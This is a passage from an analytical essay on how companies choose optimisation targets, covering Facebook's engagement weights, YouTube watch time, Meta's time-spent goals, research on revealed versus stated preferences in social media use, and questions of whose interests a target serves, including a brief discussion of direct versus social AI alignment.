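A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz describe the event points differently, with 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook could then adjust the total for how close the people involved were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

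The company based the weights partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which may be why a plain reshare earned only 5 points, still five times as much as a like.

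The other evidence came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Its data scientists used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. Facebook was short of original posts, and by this test a comment deserved a high weight if it got its recipient to write another, whether or not anyone found the comment meaningful. In a December 2017 internal note, employees wrote that the surveys "helped validate" and "fine tune" the data science findings, which suggests that the surveys had a supporting role.

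A friend's comment may well both please people and encourage them to post, so the same weight could serve both the company's interest and the users'. The experiments could not show where those interests diverged. The surveys might have, but Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organisation, told Metz that they appeared not to cover the content of posts or comments.

### Two posts under the formula

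In an invented example, Post A is a holiday photo that gets 200 likes and 2 significant comments, all from friends. Post B is an attack on a politician that gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 12 significant comments. If interactions between friends count in full, Post A earns 200 + 2 × 30 = 260 points. Post B would earn 20 + 40 × 5 + 12 × 30 = 580 points if its interactions also came from friends.

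In 2020, Facebook set the value of the angry reaction to zero. Holding the other launch weights constant shows how much that change alone could do. Post B's score also depends on who is interacting with it:

| Who interacts with Post B | Multiplier | Angry reaction worth 5 | Angry reaction worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 1 | 580 | 380 |
| Members of the same group | 0.5 | 290 | 190 |
| Strangers | 0.3 | 174 | 114 |

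Between strangers, Post B scores less than Post A's 260 points whether or not angry reactions count. In a group, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero changes the winner from Post B to Post A. Among friends, Post B wins even with that weight at zero, because comments supply 360 of its 380 points. Post A would overtake it only if a significant comment were worth fewer than 18 likes.

A furious comment and a kind one earned the same 30 points if both were long enough. Reactions were also ambiguous. An employee noted that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. The actual feed used more than 10,000 signals, so these points alone did not determine any post's position, but anyone trying to reach a large audience had good reason to start an argument.

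### Warnings and refused fixes

A Facebook employee raised the danger early, asking a "devil's advocate" question about whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts (Nieman Lab, 2021). A colleague replied, "It's possible," according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

In surveys during the summer of 2018, after the launch, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That November, an employee compared posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers, and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks on their links. The employee wrote that the financial incentives Facebook was creating did not seem "aligned with our mission". In April 2019, two researchers passed on complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that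 the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The parties had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had one to complain about a change that had cost it traffic. But the company's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction, including the angry one, to that of four likes. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and "toxic" posts. Employees proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. In 2020, after research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions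 to 1.5 likes and then that of the angry reaction to zero. When choosing between 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction, staff asked the communications department which figure would be more "externally defendable".

Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one of the documents Merrill and Oremus read, their level of activity did not change. This counts against the view that targets serve the organisations that write them. By then, at least, the angry weight was bringing Facebook no benefit it could detect, so a company that understood its interest would have dropped it sooner. Reluctance to treat emotions differently explains the delay better than profit does.

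The dispute over reshares fits the view much better. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that were predicted to get comments or shares from people further along a chain of reshares. In tests, reducing this boost limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

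Under that condition, a proposal to correct MSI was judged by its effect on MSI. If the formula wrongly counted quarrels as meaningful interaction, any change that reduced quarrels would lower the total, and would look worse the more quarrels it removed. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan to test limits on reshares in countries at risk of violence, listed the effects that employees would measure, including inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Facebook staff were now using MSI to measure growth, although the company had presented it to the public as a measure of what was good for people.

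Facebook changed course faster when MSI reduced its user numbers. By April 2018, according to Metz, it had found that the formula was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. It could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a mixed strategy of this kind. One would expect this difference in speed if companies first correct the errors that hurt them. Part of the difference may come from measurement, however, since a fall in daily users shows up at once, while a link between reactions and misinformation takes months of research to establish. That explanation no longer applied to reshares in April 2020, because tests had already shown a benefit.

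The two main press accounts conflict on whether the formula led people to spend more time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing an internal research note from November 2019, reports that time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018. They may be describing different measures or periods. If time fell, Zuckerberg's talk of a sacrifice was at least partly accurate. Both accounts say that the number of people using Facebook each day rose overall, and Metz adds that revenue did too.

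Facebook disputed the criticism. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking. She added that the company had tested the formula three times before the launch and had kept refining it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a team at Facebook worked to limit the damage. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, saying that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Stone's point is fair, but Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Backstrom's reply applies to people who pushed posts up the feed with one-character comments, each worth as much as 15 likes until 2020, but not to the reshare boost, which Facebook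 kept after its own staff had proposed a fix.

In 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said the drawbacks of engagement measures for such subjects now outweighed the benefits. By then the company had faced heavy criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January, and its surveys showed users wanted less politics.

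### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube once judged its success by how many views its videos received. From 2012, it rebuilt its service and its business around watch time, the time people spend viewing. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report the company's explanation that this would reduce clickbait. A misleading video that viewers abandon after ten seconds counts as a full view but adds hardly any watch time. In *You know what’s cool?*, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, similarly writes that time was a better guide than views to whether people enjoyed a video.

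The change was also good for business, because YouTube earns most of its revenue from advertising and, as Bergen and Shaw put it, does best when as many people as possible spend as much time there as possible. Since both reasons supported dropping views, the decision gives little evidence of YouTube's motive.

The goal for total viewing is stronger evidence for this view. YouTube set out to reach a billion hours a day, and Goodrow's post celebrates its success by calculating that one person would need more than 100,000 years to watch that much. He argues that if people watch one video to the end and abandon another, they probably preferred the first. This supports using viewing time to compare videos, but it does not show that a billion hours are better for viewers than half a billion. The total also rises when people who meant to go to bed watch one more video, and YouTube can sell advertisements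 on that video too.

According to Bergen and Shaw, YouTube uses its company-wide metrics both to build software such as the recommender and to set staff pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning then applies to both the software and the staff. The recommender isn't optimised to avoid harms that watch time leaves out, and employees whose pay depends on the same number have less reason to look for them. A separate measure for staff could have provided a check on the software, but with a shared one, a video that keeps people watching for bad reasons counts as a success for both.

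Critics inside and outside YouTube said the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube said it changed the recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged from surveys, shares and the "like" and "dislike" buttons. By 2019, it had also introduced a measure of total time on the site, including time spent on comments, and another called "quality watch time", which it was still defining. Bergen and Shaw thought vaguer measures might slow the growth of advertising revenue, so the company was apparently willing to risk that. But its interests had also changed, because in March 2017 advertisers had begun to boycott YouTube over offensive videos.

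### What the people who set the targets knew

Some of the interests in these targets seem to have gone unnoticed, and the best candidate is Facebook's use of extra posts as evidence of what users found meaningful. Its staff knew that the company wanted more posts, but Metz reports no discussion of whether this should affect the measure. The case closely fits the definition of an unexamined incentive, since the employees described their work as a search for rigorous weights and there is no sign that they were pretending.

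The original weight on anger may also belong here. Facebook gave the same weight to all five new emojis, including "love", on the theory that choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like and so signals a stronger impression. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the consequences were unintended and that press coverage wrongly implied that Facebook had decided to promote anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the weight mostly promoted other posts. Merrill and Oremus report that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights the angry reaction supplied under 4% of the points from the two together. That share would have been much larger for posts about politics or vaccines, however. The theory also had a commercial side, because posts that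 drew many reactions kept people engaged, which was central to Facebook's business.

In other cases, people noticed a problem and left it in place. From 2019, the company had data on what the angry weight promoted but left the weight in place, and it did the same with the wider reshare boost after Stepanov's briefing. Only the decision about reshares clearly put engagement first.

Sometimes a company deliberately put its own interest first. Facebook tended to give very high weights to new features that it wanted people to adopt, and a live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. This helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the Capitol riot, Facebook capped the figure at 60. It was less open about such weights in public. In 2017, when a reaction was worth five likes, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

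Goals for how much time users spend are the clearest examples of targets that serve the organisation. In an email of 28 December 2015, listed by the court exhibit archive Tech Emails, Zuckerberg set out what he hoped the company would accomplish in 2016. One aim was to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In November 2016, an employee told executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", the NZ Herald reports from exhibits in a lawsuit by Tennessee. Lawyers have also shown jurors documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which the same company owns and which has a minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg replied that he could not remember the context of an email more than ten years old, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's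 strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

These exhibits came out in lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's parent company. One of the lawsuits has led to a proposed settlement that the California Attorney General values at up to $17 billion. Opposing lawyers chose the exhibits, and a Meta spokesperson told CBS News that an earlier complaint by several states relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Such selection can exaggerate the importance of time spent relative to other goals, but it can hardly explain a numerical target in the chief executive's own email.

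In 2024, Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time on its apps. When a lawyer confronted him with the emails in a Los Angeles court in February 2026, he said that the company had once had time goals but had consciously decided to focus on usefulness instead (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The dates partly support him. Most of the internal documents that focus on time spent are from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But a company can drop a formal target for time and still judge its managers by it. In a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

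Mosseri testified that decisions which earn money at the expense of people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. If so, a patient enough company would choose much the same targets as its users would. The argument depends on how long managers will wait and on whether unhappy users leave. It also does not cover people who are harmed without being users, such as a Polish voter who has never opened Facebook but has to live with nastier politics.

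Zuckerberg told the court that his "basic assumption" was that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. If he is right, a goal for time spent was a fair proxy for value that also happened to earn money, and the emails are evidence of little more than ambition. The argument then depends on how far people's use of a service shows what they want from it, which a company's internal documents can't settle.

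## Whether what people do shows what they want

Economists call the wants they infer from a person's behaviour revealed preferences, and the wants a person reports when asked stated preferences. A company that ranks posts by predicted clicks and viewing time relies on revealed preferences, and its executives can sincerely say they are giving people what they want. Critics think that inferring wants from behaviour would lead a company to write a harmful target even if it had no wish to exploit anyone.

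### The companies' defence

The simplest version of the defence is Zuckerberg's assumption that people use valuable things more. In his Los Angeles testimony, he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. If people weren't having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" Michigan Public reports that he expected people who did not feel safe in one online community to eventually leave and join another.

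There are practical arguments too. Behaviour supplies far more data than surveys do, and it can be harder to fake. Watching a documentary for an hour costs an hour, but telling a survey that one loves documentaries costs nothing and sounds good. (This doesn't hold for every action, as the one-character comments on Facebook showed.)

A company that overrides people's choices has to substitute someone else's judgement for theirs. Experts hired by Meta had found that Instagram's appearance-enhancing filters contributed to body-image problems among girls. Zuckerberg kept the filters available but decided not to recommend them, and he described removing them as "paternalistic".

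The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, according to Huamani and Ortutay, adding that he did not think it applied. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that in an earlier deposition for a case in New Mexico, Zuckerberg had said that people sometimes use the word "addictive" colloquially and that he did not think the products worked that way. Lanier's question exposes a gap in the defence, because a rise in use cannot by itself show whether a service has become more valuable or harder to put down.

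### A better recommender at Netflix

Some of the best recent evidence for the defence comes from Netflix. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender system for a control group, while the other subscribers received every improvement its engineers released. The improvements included new model designs and different weights for actions such as plays and thumbs ratings. Compared with the control group, subscribers with the improved system changed their behaviour as follows:

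| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

These effects are small, but they come from two months of work on a mature system. An earlier Netflix study estimated that going back to the main method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people play something by 4%.

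Aridor and colleagues attribute the gains to better matching. A recommender with little data about a title tends to fall back on hits, so someone who would have enjoyed a moderately popular film is offered a hit they don't want and watches nothing. A better system shows them the film, and they play it. The recommendations did shift away from the most-played 5% of titles, mainly towards other titles in the upper half of the popularity ranking. If this explanation is right, viewing rose because the service became more useful, as Zuckerberg's assumption predicts.

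However, the study measured only viewing behaviour and thumbs ratings, and nobody asked subscribers whether they were glad of the extra viewing. The share of played titles that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, suggest that the extra plays were of marginal titles that people would otherwise have skipped. They conclude that subscribers found more titles they liked and that the average title matched their tastes about as well as before.

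Aridor and colleagues' model also allows a less favourable reading. In it, a person gets some true value U from a title, and a recommendation adds a bonus b to how attractive the title seems at the moment of choice. The person plays a recommended title if U + b is greater than zero, which is the value of doing something else. Suppose a film is worth −1 to someone who ought to be asleep, and the bonus is 2. The person plays the film, and viewing hours go up whatever the bonus represents. Aridor and colleagues interpret it as a saving in search effort, in which case the person may be better off. If it is merely the pull of whatever is on the screen, the person is worse off for watching.

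### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest at a party who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away, even while reaching for another handful. If the bowl had held salad instead, the host could safely have refilled it.

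To isolate the host's mistake, they assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. Any harm in their model therefore comes from the platform's beliefs about users, not from a conflict of interest.

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item just seen. If it finds the item appealing, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If not, the reflective self can choose to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may then lose control. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

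Three numbers describe the content of a feed. The value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while that self is still interested. The span, q, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue. The "moreishness", p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. A fourth number, W, is what the user would gain by spending the time one item takes on something else.

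A session then has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is interested, and the user gains v − W from each item on average. This phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the reflective self has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding up the phases gives the expected session length, E(T), and the expected net value to the user, E(S):

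E(T) = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E(S) = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The platform can observe the length of a session but not its value. If p is zero and the value of items stays the same, this does no harm, because a longer session can only mean that the user was interested for longer. But a rise in p also lengthens the session, by adding items the user doesn't want.

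### Two feeds with the same test result

In an invented example, a feed of science videos resembles salad and a feed of celebrity gossip resembles crisps. An item in either feed is worth 3 while the user is interested, and the time it takes is worth 1. The science feed holds the user's interest for longer (its "span"), while the gossip feed is more moreish, or harder to stop using. Engineers then test a change that lengthens the science feed's span and another that makes the gossip feed more moreish.

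| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.75 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 7.75 |
| Science after the change | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| Gossip | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gossip after the change | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

If the service chooses between the original feeds by session length, it picks gossip, and the user gets a net value of 1 instead of 7.75. In an A/B test, each of the two changes adds one item to the average session, so a service that measures only length would launch both, even though the first makes the user better off by 2 and the second makes the user worse off by 1.

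If the engineers push the gossip feed's moreishness even slightly above 0.8, the net value turns negative, so the user stops opening the app and session length drops from 6 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. This is an answer to Zuckerberg's question about why people would keep using a product they don't enjoy. They stay as long as using the app is no worse than not using it, so a company that waits for them to leave may first remove all the benefit they got from it.

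Moreishness can come with value, though. Suppose that q is 0.5 and that an item's value is 2 when p is zero and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 added to p. As p rises from zero to 0.5, the user's net value goes up from 2 to 3, and the session lengthens from two items to three. Up to that point, increasing engagement helps the user. Beyond it, the unwanted items take away more than the better content adds. Sessions are longest, at over seven items, when p is about 0.84, and the net value there is again zero.

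Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can happen without any loss of self-control. Someone with a dripping tap might watch two short videos worth 5 each or a series of five worth 2 each. After subtracting 1 for each video watched, the short videos have a net value of 8 and the series has a net value of 5. The series still gets more engagement because it takes longer to explain the repair.

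Conversely, maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if p is at most 0.05 and every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, then a user whose best possible session has four items loses at most about 1 out of a net value of 8. A service with content like this can safely rely on behaviour to show what users want.

A platform needs other evidence to find out what kind of content it has. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay. Users of the invented science feed would report hardly any unwanted items, while users of the gossip feed would say they had wanted two items and watched five. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also suggest a break during the session, because people who are still interested will carry on and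 people who are merely hooked will tend to leave.

Defenders of engagement can reasonably reply that Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who plans to watch a lecture but watches football instead may have been right to switch. The model also assumes that people accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. If they do, the Netflix result is stronger evidence for the defenders than it first seemed, because subscribers came back on more days, and the reflective self decides whether to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend tracking how many people use a service as well as how long they stay. The dispute therefore depends partly on how well people predict their own use, and on what they choose when they can decide in advance.

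### Paying people to use less

Economists have tested this by getting people to quit social media or use it less. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

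They also kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended, and put a lower price on access to it than before. This is a problem for the defence, because if a month away makes people value a service less, the price they asked while still using it may have overstated what they gained from it. In a 2025 paper, Allcott and other researchers reported a smaller improvement in well-being, about 0.05 standard deviations, after people left Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks.

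But an improvement in average well-being doesn't show that people used Facebook against their own wishes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, address that question more directly with a 2020 experiment. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app on their phones that measured time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

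Researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of certain apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

Another group received no payment, only a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day. Nobody had to use the tool, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A person with no self-control problem would have no reason to pay for the tool, since they could just close the app.

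Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That figure depends on the model, while the 16% reduction is what people achieved with the tool. They may have wanted to cut down further, since they consistently underestimated their future phone use. This underestimation weakens the assumption that people who return to an app have correctly judged what the visit will be worth.

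The experiment compares two kinds of behaviour rather than words with actions, because setting a limit or paying for one is also behaviour. Participants behaved one way when they decided for tomorrow and another way with the app open, and revealed preference gives no rule for choosing between the two. Treating viewing time as the target gives all the weight to the choice people make with the app open.

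The results also support part of the defence. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. For 22%, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day, while for 13% they added more than 100. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On these figures, most people benefit from social media overall, even if they use it too much. Companies, however, judge a ranking change by the minutes it adds. If a company already has most of the time people want to give it, any extra minutes it gains are more likely to be unwanted than the average minute.

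The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment ran during the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. Weighting the sample to resemble the national population raised the estimate. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and think fewer would have set them without that help.

That guidance matters when interpreting how people use the tools that companies offer. At a trial in August 2026, Mosseri objected to a lawyer's emphasis on how few young people used an Instagram feature that encourages breaks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Allcott and colleagues note that people rarely use existing limit-setting tools partly because companies bury them in settings menus, so low use may reflect where a company puts a tool as well as how many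 people want it.

### When everyone would rather leave together

People can also be worse off with perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later make some of them a real offer based on their answers, so it paid to be honest. The questions then changed what would happen to everyone else's accounts. The average answers from people who used each app were these:

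| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after the other participants at the university have been offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Both apps make students substantially better off according to the first row, the usual measure of revealed preference, but according to the last row, the average user would rather nobody on campus had them.

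The two measures compare using the app with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be the value of using it when a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) the value of staying off it when they do. The usual measure is u(1, X) − u(0, X). The value of the app's existence is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0) is life without the app and counts as zero. For TikTok, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be about −$79. Staying off TikTok while others use it therefore leaves a student about $79 worse off than if the app didn't exist, and joining reduces the loss to $24. The student is right to join, but would have been better off if TikTok had never reached the campus.

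*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would pay for the whole campus to leave it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying, and the main one for 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. To check that students weren't simply hostile to technology, the researchers also asked about map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without those.

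The exact amounts should be treated with caution. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The study would go ahead on a campus only if two-thirds of students joined, and participants in the Instagram survey thought there was about a 45% chance of that. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so doubt about the plan probably did not cause the result. A more serious problem is that 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to take a month off, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. A month off on one campus differs from abolishing the app, and the 33% figure gives less support to the claim that most users are trapped. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for everyone to take a month off, and 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

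Asking each user about their own experience may not reveal the problem. A student might truthfully say in a survey that they were glad they opened Instagram that evening, because they would otherwise have missed an invitation. A target based on that answer would count the session as a success. Behaviour and surveys can both accurately show whether one person should use the app today without showing whether its users are better off because it exists.

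### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Kleinberg and colleagues' diagnosis would apply even to a platform with no advertisers, so it differs from one that blames the company's interests. They give the example of a browser plug-in that reorders a feed on the user's behalf. If the plug-in had only the user's activity to go on, it too would favour whatever kept the user engaged. Removing the profit motive would not be enough to correct the target without some evidence of what people want on reflection.

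The two explanations can be impossible to tell apart from outside. In the gossip example, raising moreishness to 0.8 produces the longest sessions, so a company that sincerely took session length as a measure of happiness would choose that value, and so would a company that cared only about how many advertisements it could show. The sincere company, unlike the other, would want to know if it was wrong, and would change the target when surveys showed that users regretted most of what they watched.

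The other company has little reason to ask users about regret. At its original setting, the gossip feed shows five items per session, of which users want two. If the company discovered this and removed the unwanted items, it would lose 60% of its advertising space. Knowing this would help the company only if users were close to quitting, and it could check for that in its user numbers without asking anyone. An incentive can therefore survive unexamined even if everyone involved is honest.

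Competition might make it harder for companies to keep believing that what people do shows what they want. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that people cannot easily leave a dominant platform while everyone they know is on it, so the company can neglect their experience without losing them. TikTok's arrival counts against this argument, because its rivals copied its feed and continued to optimise engagement. Cooper and Arnao reply that the competitors all depend on advertising and so have the same incentives. Netflix, which relies mainly on subscriptions, has less to gain from an hour of unwanted viewing, but its recommender also optimises plays and thumbs ratings, as proxies for whether members will stay.

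Interest and error are harder to separate in the students' case. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that when people join a product to avoid being left out, its maker can profit by making life worse for those who don't have it. Their example is the green bubbles that mark Android messages on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people without one. A company that did this deliberately would be acting out of self-interest, not a mistaken belief about what its customers wanted.

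People in the industry were aware of the idea that behaviour can mislead. Kleinberg and colleagues thank Goodrow, who had defended watch time at YouTube, for his feedback on their paper. Companies already have the behavioural data and the means to survey the same users, so they could check whether behaviour shows what users want far more cheaply than anyone else. Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have access to platforms' data too, which would allow them to check even where a company would rather not.

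## The view that no target is neutral

Suppose a company wrote its target without mistakes, had no interest in profit and knew exactly what everyone affected by its service wanted. It would still have to decide how much each person's wants should count. On this view, better engineering can't settle that question because it has no correct answer, and every target favours some people over others, even if it looks purely technical.

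In an invented example, a service can choose between three feeds. The numbers show what each feed is worth to a heavy user, an occasional user, and a neighbour who never uses the service but has to live with its effect on local politics.

| Feed | Heavy user | Occasional user | Neighbour | Total for users | Total for all three | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | −2 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
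| Y | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

A service that adds up the value to its users picks Feed X. If it counts the neighbour too, it picks Feed Y, and if it maximises the value to whoever is worst off, it picks Feed Z. People can read the numbers correctly and still disagree about which feed to pick.

### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

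In their example, Mark builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because his target left out something he cares about. If he finds out and carries on, the software and the harm are the same, but the system has done what he wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment.

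Korinek and Balwit complain that researchers often define alignment as doing what "we" want without specifying who "we" are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the usual answer, which is that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences and a system serving many should satisfy their aggregate preferences. But preferences can be hard to aggregate. Suppose a service must choose one of three feeds for three people. One person ranks the feeds X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority would vote to replace any feed the service chose.

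The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it is general. Under a few modest conditions, no method of combining people's rankings always gives a consistent result unless one person's ranking decides everything. The table of feeds avoids the problem on the assumption that one scale can measure how much a feed matters to different people, but somebody has to choose that scale.

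### From a good lead to a credit score

A team can settle whose interests count without noticing. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and carried out more than 50 interviews. The company owned a business, called CarCorp in the paper, that collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

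CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team went through a series of targets:

| What counted as a good lead | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| One of high quality | Staff disagreed about what quality meant |
| Someone a dealer could finance | Dealers had different rules for approving loans |
| Someone a particular dealer was likely to finance | Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp |
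| Someone with a high credit score | CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of leads, as ranges that overlapped |
| Someone with a score above 500 | Too many people were in the range from 476 to 525 |

The best model for that last range did only slightly better than a coin toss, and the company later halted the project.

Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but together they changed who would get help. If CarCorp had matched people with the dealers most likely to finance them, almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. With a cut-off at 500, someone with a score of 480 might have reached no dealer, even if one would have approved the loan. Matching looks fairer in this respect, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they had tended to overlook. Passi and Barocas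 conclude that the fairer target depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or correcting dealers' biases.

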